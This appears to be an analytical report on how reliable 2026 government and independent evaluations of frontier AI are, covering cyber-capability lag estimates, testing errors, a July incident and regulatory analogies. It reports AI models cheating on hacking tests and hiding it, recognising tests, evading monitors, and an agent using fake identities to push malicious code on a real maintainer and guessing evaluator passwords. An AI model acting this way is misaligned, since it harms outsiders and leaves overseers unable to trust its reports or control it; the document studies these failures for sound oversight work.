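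In July the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model from Moonshot AI. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) one week after the model launched and before anyone could download it. The way the model was hosted limited which tests they could run, so they still had some of the usual access problems.

One test was ExploitBench, a public set of 41 real flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had reported a score of 21.4% for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark, with a stated error of 0.9 points, and neither publication explains the difference. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

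The other test was The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small company. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack once in ten attempts. Lutnick correctly posted that the result showed America was still in the lead. But a model "significantly below" the best can still be a serious new danger. Four months earlier, AISI had reported that no model it tested could complete this attack. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, which is almost what AISI had said about Claude Mythos Preview in April.

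### How far behind are open models?

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that leading open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short hacking tasks, a lag of four months, and Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones, a lag of nearly seven.

DeepSeek V4 Pro doesn't fit this range very well. It was five months behind on the short tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best closed model of its time. Its lag there must have been more than seven months, which is closer to CAISI's eight months than the headline suggests. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to bring out their full ability. The older range of 6 to 10 months comes from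 internal tests, so outsiders can't check how much the gap has narrowed.

Independent researchers get similar figures for hacking. According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research used 291 tasks to estimate in spring 2026 that open models were about 5.7 months behind the best models, and it put all its data online. It also found that the length of tasks the best models could handle had been doubling every 5.7 months, so open models could manage tasks about half as long.

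The research group Epoch AI estimates that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, is 6-7 months behind the top closed models on cyber (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) compares it with the top closed models of "6-7 months ago", counting back from late October. Anthropic had just announced Mythos Preview six and a half months before then. If the lag were counted from GLM-5.3's launch in August instead, it would be a little over four months.

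The date of measurement matters because a lag grows every day until a better open model comes out. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on a general index when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, although neither it nor the American model it matched had changed.

| Source | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
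|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus | Open models in spring 2026 | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months, or just over 4 at launch |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3 | General | 95 days at release |
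| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days at release |

CAISI's estimate of how far Chinese models lag in hacking is at the short end of the range, whereas you would expect a longer estimate from a body that plays down Chinese models. AISI and the independent groups found only slightly longer lags, which suggests that CAISI isn't exaggerating the threat from China either, as a government might want to.

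The estimates of general ability are further apart, with CAISI's six and eight months at least twice Raschka's figures. CAISI and Raschka cover different models, and CAISI gives a lot of weight to long tasks and hidden tests, on which Chinese models do worst. These differences can explain the disagreement without bias, though bias can't be ruled out.

In December the AI Security Institute reported that the gap in hacking ability had "broadly held". Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, performed about as well on three new cyber ranges as Claude Mythos 5, released in June.

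### Why an ally's agreement counts for less

Suppose every tester will report a lag if a Chinese model really lags. If it doesn't lag, a biased or badly designed test will lead one government to report a lag 30% of the time. A single report then has a likelihood ratio of about 3. A second report raises the ratio to about 11 if the second tester's mistakes are independent of the first's. But a close partner with similar tests might repeat the mistake 80% of the time, which would raise the ratio only to about 4. A tester who would prefer the opposite result might repeat it just 5% of the time, which would raise the ratio to about 67.

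The Kimi K3 assessment is one set of tests and should count once, even though it has two governments' names on it. The institutes' results on GLM-5.2 are better confirmation because they came from different tests. CAISI used ExploitBench and its own hacking challenges, AISI used 70 tasks of its own, and both found the model level with Opus 4.6. But CAISI runs its agent tests with Inspect, AISI's software, so a fault in Inspect could affect both institutes' results. AISI also relies on American companies for early access to their models, which gives it a mild reason not to embarrass them.

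Outsiders can check a good part of this work, because they can download the Chinese models and many of the tests are public. They can't fully check the American results, because both institutes tested the hacking abilities of closed American models with the developers' filters switched off, and ordinary researchers can't get those versions. Estimates of how far the Chinese models lag therefore still depend on American developers' cooperation, even though testing the Chinese models doesn't. Switching off the filters also makes the gap look wider than it is for a criminal who can use only the public versions.

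GLM-5.3 has had the widest range of testers. CAISI's assessment, published on 17 September, is still its latest report on a particular model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) relay CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking. They also found that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so their agreement with CAISI adds little. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security firm Irregular also called GLM-5.3 the strongest open model it had tested. The model completed 3 of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios at least once.

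Confirmation is worth more when it comes from people with the opposite interest. Z.ai had every reason to report a smaller gap, but its own figures gave GLM-5.3 54.4% on ExploitBench and an American rival 78.0%, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) defends open models and thinks people exaggerated the harm they would do, but accepts that GLM-5.3 is as capable as Mythos Preview.

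Lambert also describes an experiment in which Epoch AI researchers used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. Epoch AI is outside government, so its result is a reason to believe that GLM-5.3 can produce working attacks even if you don't trust CAISI.

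## Studies of errors in the tests themselves

Independent researchers who repeat a government institute's test can get the same wrong answer by making the same mistake, since most testers use similar methods. AISI spent a good part of 2026 measuring the errors in those methods, often by studying its own tests. A few of the errors exaggerate what a model can do, but more understate it.

### Cheating

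On 21 July 2026, AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of how often models break the rules of its capture-the-flag hacking tests. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model took a shortcut to the goal by going outside the task's stated scope or doing something the rules forbade. Without being prompted to cheat, some models searched the internet for the solution, and others attacked a system that wasn't the target or probed the test software for the answer.

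AISI tested five models with 475 runs each, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). All five tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts GPT-5.4's rate at 14.1%, or about 67 runs. More capable models didn't cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones, so AISI thinks the way a developer trains a model affects cheating more than the model's raw ability does. AISI's data come from hacking tests, so they don't establish how often models cheat in other tests, such as chemistry tests, although its post begins by mentioning cheating in "all of our capability evaluations".

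AISI had another language model read the record of every run to find the cheating. AISI adjusted this monitor to reduce false alarms and checked it against cheating that people had already found. The monitor still misses some cheating, so AISI treats the measured rates as lower bounds. People probably notice clumsy cheating more easily than subtle cheating, so the monitor may miss more than the check suggested.

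When asked, the models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, often didn't mention the cheating. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took the action anyway.

Undetected cheating makes a model look more capable than it is. AISI says it manually reviews the transcripts behind all its published capability results and that, to the best of its knowledge, no cheating in them went undetected. Suppose a model can't solve a task honestly, tries to cheat in 14% of its runs, and succeeds in a quarter of those attempts. Without review, there is a 30% chance of at least one false success in ten runs. If reviewers catch nine out of ten false successes, the chance falls to about 3%. Review matters most for claims that a model has solved something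 for the first time, because the evidence may be only two or three successes in ten runs.

A regulator would have the same problem with cheating. Deeper access would help a little, because AISI couldn't see the full chain of thought of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 in this study, but models often don't mention the cheating in their reasoning. More time would help more, since AISI warns that fast release schedules may not leave outside testers enough time to verify their results. AISI also says that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

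### Computing budgets

Most other faults lower a model's score. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examines 6,390 transcripts of the institute's own tests. The problems it reports include refusals and faults in the model's use of tools, both of which can look like a lack of ability to someone who sees only the score.

The computing budget, which testers set in tokens, is a less obvious cause of low scores. The AI Security Institute (AISI) explained in March 2026 that tight limits once had little effect on scores, because older models soon got stuck and gained almost nothing from a larger budget. By the summer, AISI's *More compute, more capability* had presented evidence from several fields that newer models keep improving as the budget grows.

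For this study, AISI raised the token budget in steps and recorded how the scores changed. No model solved about 8% of its narrow hacking tasks with a budget below 10 million tokens, and some of those tasks took up to 50 million. On software tasks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. No model could finish The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a small company, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

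The effect isn't universal. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues compared up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. They likewise warn that a low score at a single tight budget may reflect the test rather than the model. A reader should check whether the score was still rising when the testers stopped. If it had levelled off, a larger budget would probably have made little difference.

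A tight token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, because the computing a model needs rises with the time a skilled human would take. The error can therefore be very large for the best models. AISI estimated that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, these models could complete hacking tasks that take a human about 2 hours, with an 80% success rate. With 50 million tokens, the estimate for the same models was 14 hours. A report that gives only the lower figure understates the length of task they can handle by a factor of about seven.

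Comparisons can also be unfair when every model gets the same budget. Newer models gain more from extra computing, so a low limit hides part of their lead over older ones and makes progress look slower than it is. For models released in the past year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI used the lower limit when it estimated earlier that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If the same correction applied, the doubling time would be about three months, and a null result would go out of date even sooner.

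A regulator with the legal power to demand models would still underestimate new ones, as AISI did, if it kept the old budget limit. Legal powers could give testers more time, however. A run on AISI's hardest range can take almost two days, so a tester with four days could fit in only two runs one after the other. Testers can run several copies at once, but then they can't easily look at the results, fix a problem and try again. A guaranteed testing period would give them time to do that.

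### The same test in different hands

Two institutes can also get different scores from the same test, and it is often hard to tell which is right. For example, the two published ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2 differ by nearly three times CAISI's stated error. A margin of error usually covers random variation in the runs but not the choice of prompts, tools and limits, which can differ between teams.

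Several national institutes have run joint tests to study such choices. In July 2025 the AI Security Institute announced the results of an exercise on AI agents that covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. The stated aim was to improve the methods for testing agents, not to rank models. The institutes' international network was still working out best practice when it met in Seoul in July 2026, and its statement listed open questions about measurement. Until the institutes settle on common methods, readers shouldn't give much weight to a difference of a few points between two institutes' scores. The direction of the error isn't predictable, and legal powers wouldn't remove it, because two regulators could also choose different settings.

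### Models that recognise a test

AISI has also studied evaluation awareness. *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, published in April 2026, describes an experiment in which AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox (an isolated testing environment). AISI asked the agent to find out as much as it could about how and why it was there.

The agent identified AISI by name from traces in the network settings. It also worked out the full name of an employee who was operating it, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research from a list of more than a thousand model names. AISI tried to hide the clues after each round, but the agent kept finding other ways to get the same information. Removing every clue may not help, because an unusually empty environment is also a clue.

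AISI had told OpenClaw to look for clues, so the experiment shows that an agent can identify its tester, not that agents usually do. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) measures both how readily models distinguish a test from real use and how well they can do it. The two can differ widely. In simulated hacking challenges that AISI ran in the autumn, Anthropic's Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in a test of its conduct in only 2% of runs, but correctly identified the purpose in 45% of cases when AISI asked.

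Järviniemi and colleagues, who ran those challenges, separate two beliefs that distort test results. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may do things it wouldn't do to real people, so the test exaggerates its bad behaviour. A model that thinks someone is checking its conduct may behave unusually well, so the test makes it look safer than it is. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models. AISI's September finding that Astra often attacked outsiders in simulations is therefore harder to interpret than the same finding would be for an older model.

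Anthropic has published its own measurements of how often a model's internal workings show signs that it treats the situation as a test and lets this affect a substantive choice. According to the figures cheema (2026) quotes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, these signs appeared in 43% of the transcripts in an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. He objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how recognising a test changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

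The objection is sound, because the correction a reader should make depends on both figures. In the worst case, the model always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share r of tests and misbehaves in 1% of all test runs, it misbehaves in 1%/(1 − r) of the runs where it doesn't recognise the test. At r = 43% this is 1.8%, which is still low. At r = 98% it is 50%, so a good test result is almost useless.

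A model would recognise a regulator's test as easily as AISI's. But testers can measure the problem better if they have access to the model's internal workings. Anthropic can look for recognition inside the model, whereas AISI relied on what the models wrote and how they answered questions. With that access, an outside tester could check whether a model suspects a test but leaves this out of its written reasoning.

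### The incident of July 2026

All these errors occurred together in a test in late July. AISI was comparing an old cyber range with a new one, using 122 runs across seven models. On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August, explains that agents had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a real open-source project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. A human reviewer caught the code and rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm.

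The institute counted 19 such actions in ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. If the runs had been independent, the estimated range for Mythos 5's true rate under these conditions, based on nine runs out of 43, would be 10% to 36%. But one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. Because the runs affected one another, the uncertainty is larger than that range suggests.

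AISI accepts that its own choices contributed. It had allowed internet access, to give the agents what a human attacker would have, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had thought this unnecessary for models that developers had trained to behave well. Nobody watched the runs live. AISI also admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models became more capable.

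According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI also mistakenly put a part of the network off limits in some of the instructions, although the agent needed it for the intended solution. Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden part in seven of the ten runs with these instructions. Such a task is misleading as a capability test, because an agent that obeys the rules has to fail and one that breaks them may pass. It probably also exaggerates how often a model would overstep in ordinary work. The mistake doesn't fully explain the overstepping, though, since AISI found that agents also overstepped in some runs with correct instructions.

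The internet access and disabled filters don't reflect how the public uses these models, and AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. The incident is therefore strong evidence that a model can do this without being asked, but weak evidence of how often it would.

A regulator could have made every one of these mistakes, because having legal powers doesn't correct a faulty prompt or ensure that someone monitors a test as it runs. Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, called for real-time oversight and said that detecting problems afterwards wouldn't be enough. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October, it was resuming most of them after tightening internet access, introducing live monitoring and changing how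 it designs tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Tests are harder without internet access, so later scores may be a little low.

### Two analyses of one incident

AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of the incident on 23 October. The analyses weren't fully independent, because the two groups worked closely together and discussed their findings. A few researchers on each side read the unredacted transcripts.

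AISI wanted to know why Mythos 5 had attacked a real maintainer while describing that person as part of the exercise. Agents on long tasks periodically summarise their work so they can continue when their working memory fills up. Järviniemi and colleagues took such a summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 clarifications stating or implying that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access.

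When asked after about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. But even with 16 clarifications, it still attacked in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Other models showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions, though this partly depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

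Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid reason, all of which favoured carrying on, and called this "motivated reasoning". A model's remark that its surroundings are fake therefore shouldn't excuse what it does next. OpenAI found such remarks in 0.76% of cases where its own staff were using a model for real work.

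AISI then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios resembling the incident. The table gives the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
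| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Two of the low figures may understate the risk. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because of perceived practical obstacles, so it might attack if an attack were easier. The computing-budget error also affected this test of behaviour, because Opus 4.8 ran out of space in 153 of its 200 runs. AISI thinks its rate might be higher in longer tests.

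AISI reportedly couldn't test Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5.5 before launch, but both are in the table, so it had obtained them by October, with the hacking filters off. The published government result for the two models covers only their conduct in these simulations, not how well they can hack.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also covers the eight other runs in which Mythos 5 overstepped. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic found that in six of them the model repeatedly tried to guess the evaluation computer's password. In August AISI had written that no agent had tried to attack its systems. The two statements conflict unless AISI didn't count that computer as one of its systems. Either way, AISI's public account had left out the password guessing.

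Anthropic and AISI both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they compared and that newer models were far less aggressive. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed. AISI says it can't confidently credit training, because Anthropic's newer models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their conduct, and AISI's data can't separate the two explanations. These positions are compatible, although XenoSpectrum presents them as a disagreement.

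As a rough check, suppose Mythos 5.1 behaved no better than Mythos 5 and would attack in 60% of runs unless it recognised the test. It would have to recognise the test in 99.5% of runs to bring the attack rate down to 0.3%. Anthropic's audit found that recognition affected Mythos 5.1's choices in 35% of transcripts, which would reduce the rate only to 39%. AISI's scenarios may have been much easier to recognise than Anthropic's, since all 100 followed the same pattern. Still, recognition would have to be almost universal to explain the whole improvement, so training probably accounts for some of it.

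The remaining risk may not be 0.3%. In September, eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that, in an assessment by Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The scenarios and definitions differ from AISI's, but the newer model did a good deal worse on the developer's own test than on the government's. The safest reading is that Mythos 5.1 behaves better than Mythos 5, but by an unknown amount.

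AISI suspects that training rewarded Mythos 5 for finishing tasks even when its reasoning was bad, but confirming this would take information about the training that Anthropic has and AISI lacks. A body with the legal power to demand training records wouldn't have to wait for the developer to share them, although it would still need people who could interpret them.

### What AISI's candour is worth

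AISI disclosed most of these errors itself, and some outsiders think better of it for doing so. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, called the institute "a good group" that was trying to think things through, according to Inside AI Policy's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). How much credit a body deserves for disclosing its errors depends on whether it could have kept them secret.

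Suppose a candid institute discloses 90% of its serious errors, while a less candid one might disclose 80% of those that outsiders are likely to discover anyway but only 20% of those they would never see. Disclosing an error that outsiders are likely to discover is then hardly any evidence of candour, with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, while disclosing one they would never see has a ratio of 4.5.

The July incident is closer to the first kind. The malicious code was on a public website, strangers had seen it, and AISI needed the website's help to clean up. OpenAI and Anthropic had also disclosed their own incidents by the end of July. The budget study, the faulty instructions and AISI's admission that it had been slow to reconsider internet access are better evidence, because outsiders would probably never have learned about them. AISI also published a less flattering explanation of the newer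 models' behaviour than Anthropic did, though AISI depends on Anthropic for access. But an analysis that concentrates on the model's failings takes some attention away from AISI's own.

A research body can disclose an error without fixing it. In the cheating study of 21 July, AISI described an earlier test that it had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems, and set off a security alert. AISI then strengthened its defences but left internet access on. Four days after the study came out, agents with internet access, some of them given another unsolvable task, began acting against outsiders.

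A body searching its own records can also miss relevant ones. Anthropic's first search for similar incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had overlooked a set of transcripts, in which the company found a fourth incident while preparing material for METR, the outside group that was to review the case. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

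METR is due to review AISI's incident too. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had scanned about 40,000 of its old transcripts for similar behaviour by early August. If such a scan finds nothing, the value of that result depends on the scan's detection rate. AISI could measure this rate by adding transcripts from the July runs and counting how many the scan picks out.

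## Whether legal powers make findings more reliable

A regulator with legal powers could have made most of the testing mistakes that AISI found in its own work in 2026. Legal powers might still improve findings by changing what testers can see and their incentive to report honestly. No controlled study has compared AI testers with and without these powers, so the evidence has to come from other fields. The most rigorous study is about factory pollution in western India.

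### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays an auditor, who is supposed to visit in three seasons of the year, measure pollutants in the air and wastewater, and report to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which the researchers and the board randomly chose about half of 473 factories and changed this arrangement for them.

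The board already had legal powers under the old system. It could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and it could close factories that broke the limits, or cut off their water and electricity. About 10% of the factories had lost their utilities at least once in the year before the study. But an auditor who reported honestly risked losing the client. Factories also paid only 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

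The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory in the new scheme, and the factory had to accept the choice. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how well an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

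Late in the second year, the colleges also made back-checks at a sample of factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors there had reported only 7% of factories above the legal limit for soot and other airborne particles, but the back-checks found 59% above it. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings were also just below the limit. They placed 73% of factories between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% in the back-checks.

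The table covers all the pollutants. The first two rows follow from the published estimates. The other two come from a rough calculation that assumes auditors never reported a clean reading as dirty.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Share of violations that auditors reported as passes | 65% | 14% |
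| Chance that a reported pass was a real one | 66% | 92% |

A reported pass had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5 under the old system, so it was weak evidence of compliance. The new system raised the ratio to about 7. A reported violation was strong evidence under either system, because auditors had little reason to invent one.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The new system also lowered average factory pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions.

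The board could punish factories and auditors under both systems, so that power can't explain the difference. The changes that mattered were in who chose the auditor, who paid, and whether anyone checked the work. The experiment made these changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed, although Duflo and colleagues have weaker, non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. The scheme did depend on one legal power, since factories had to accept the auditor they were given. Without that requirement, the dirtiest factories might have refused.

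A legal duty didn't produce complete coverage either. The penalty for not submitting an audit was closure, but between 26% and 36% of factories in each group submitted none in a given year. Some had closed or changed their products, and others disputed that the rule applied to them.

Taxpayers, not developers, fund AISI and CAISI, which is an important difference from the old Gujarat auditors. There is also no evidence that either institute has made up a result. The outside auditors that six American AI companies are due to hire resemble the Gujarat auditors much more closely, since each company will choose and pay its own. But the institutes share one weakness with the old auditors, because they need the goodwill of the companies they test to be let in again.

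Back-checks are also harder to arrange for AI. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney with the same equipment ten days later. To repeat a test on an unreleased model, a second institute would need the same version with the same safeguards switched off, perhaps within days of its launch. Both kinds of auditor in Gujarat also arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could turn on its filters for the day. Honest auditors can't correct for that, just as honest AI testers can't easily correct for a model that behaves well because it recognises a test.

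### Air crashes, face recognition and the 737 MAX

The US National Transportation Safety Board can compel evidence about an air crash but can't order changes, yet airlines, manufacturers and the aviation regulator have adopted most of its recommendations. The board doesn't license aircraft, so it has no earlier decision of its own to defend, and US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. Its record is good evidence that a body can produce trusted findings without the power to act on them.

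The board still relies on companies for expertise. Under its "party system", the manufacturer and the airline send staff to help with the investigation, because they know the aircraft best. Lebow and colleagues, who studied the board for the RAND research institute in the late 1990s, warned that companies facing lawsuits had a conflict of interest in this role. AISI has a similar problem when it needs a developer's advice on how to get the best performance from a model. The analogy is weaker in other respects. Crash investigators explain an event that has already happened and can check their theories against wreckage and flight recorders, while AI testers try to find out what a model could do before it does it.

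NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, has tested face recognition software since 2000 without either power. Developers volunteer their algorithms, and NIST runs them on its own computers with photographs the developers have never seen. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) reports tests of 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million images. Many of the algorithms wrongly matched pictures of different people 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. The result embarrassed much of the industry, but developers kept submitting their software, partly because buyers look at NIST's scores.

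A voluntary tester can therefore publish harsh findings and keep its access if companies would lose business by staying away. But NIST's face recognition results cover only what developers submit. Amazon, which was selling face recognition to police at the time, didn't submit its system for the 2019 study. A developer can also submit a different version from the one it sells. Face recognition is also much easier to test than the abilities of a general AI model. NIST knows which photographs show the same person, so every answer is right or wrong, and it can run the same test on hundreds of algorithms. A leading AI developer also has less to gain from a government score, because its customers can try the model themselves.

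The Boeing 737 MAX shows that a regulator can have every relevant power and still approve an unsafe aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could demand any document and refuse to certify the plane, but it delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. New flight software could push the plane's nose down based on data from a single sensor. Boeing's early safety analysis assumed that the software could move the stabiliser on the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. After flight tests, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and some of the FAA officials who needed to know didn't learn of the change. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

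The FAA was also slow to use its powers. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the aircraft would have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The agency warned pilots but let the plane keep flying. In 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board, which has no power to ground aircraft, criticised the assumptions about pilots' reactions used to certify the plane.

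Delegation isn't inevitable, so the case doesn't prove that regulators are unreliable. Aviation regulators with the same powers had overseen a long fall in the rate of fatal crashes. The FAA was also deciding whether an aircraft met detailed standards built up over decades, and AI has hardly any such standards. But the case does show that a result can be unsound even when a body with legal powers endorses it, so a reader still needs to know who ran the test.

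In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes from high-risk industries and found that the best division of work between public and private auditors depends on how dangerous the product is, how sensitive the information is, and how much it costs to verify a company's claims. AI scores high on all three, so they recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests that need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public supervision could handle tests that don't need this access, as well as audits of security and management. Public bodies would need extensive access to models and, in a large jurisdiction, perhaps hundreds of staff, as in nuclear safety.

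This comparison suggests that compulsory access makes findings more reliable, but that skill matters just as much. AISI is stronger on skill than on compulsory access. The evidence comes from case studies, not measured error rates, so it can't show how much more accurate a finding becomes when the tester gains a legal power.

American courts have long had to decide how much weight to give an official view that doesn't bind them. In *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), employees of a Texas meat-packing plant wanted overtime pay for nights they spent on call in case of fire. The federal official in charge of wage law had published his opinion on such cases, but courts didn't have to follow it. The Supreme Court held that the weight of such an opinion depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the matter, whether its reasoning is valid, and whether it is consistent with the agency's earlier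 and later statements. These factors give an opinion "power to persuade, if lacking power to control". The test concerns interpretations of law, so it needs some adjustment for AI evaluations, which are measurements. Thoroughness and sound reasoning still matter, but consistency is a less reliable sign of quality, because an institute should revise its estimate when a better experiment gives a different result.

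### The case for compulsory access

In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, the research group that had earlier called evaluations meaningless without enforcement, proposed a dedicated UK regulator for AI developers. According to MLex, the regulator would have powers to compel access to models for testing, set conditions for their public release and intervene when it identified harms. In September, Parliament's human rights committee also asked for a new oversight body, which would cover the entire AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*).

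The fullest British proposal is *Guardrails for growth*, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November 2026. The MPs called AISI's work "invaluable" but pointed out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government and a company disagree about safety. They listed ten gaps in British law, including no powers to compel access or halt a release, no independent checks on companies' safety claims, no compulsory incident reports and no protection for whistleblowers.

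In June, according to Hansard, a peer told the House of Lords that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 before launch, including a way to extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The peer wanted AISI to have the power to delay or prevent such launches. If the account is right, AISI had enough access to find the flaws and lacked only the power to act on them.

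A power to block releases could reduce some errors in findings and increase others. If a finding of danger could cost a company billions, testers would expect a legal challenge and check their work more carefully, which should reduce false alarms. But they might also demand more proof before reporting a danger, and so miss more real dangers.

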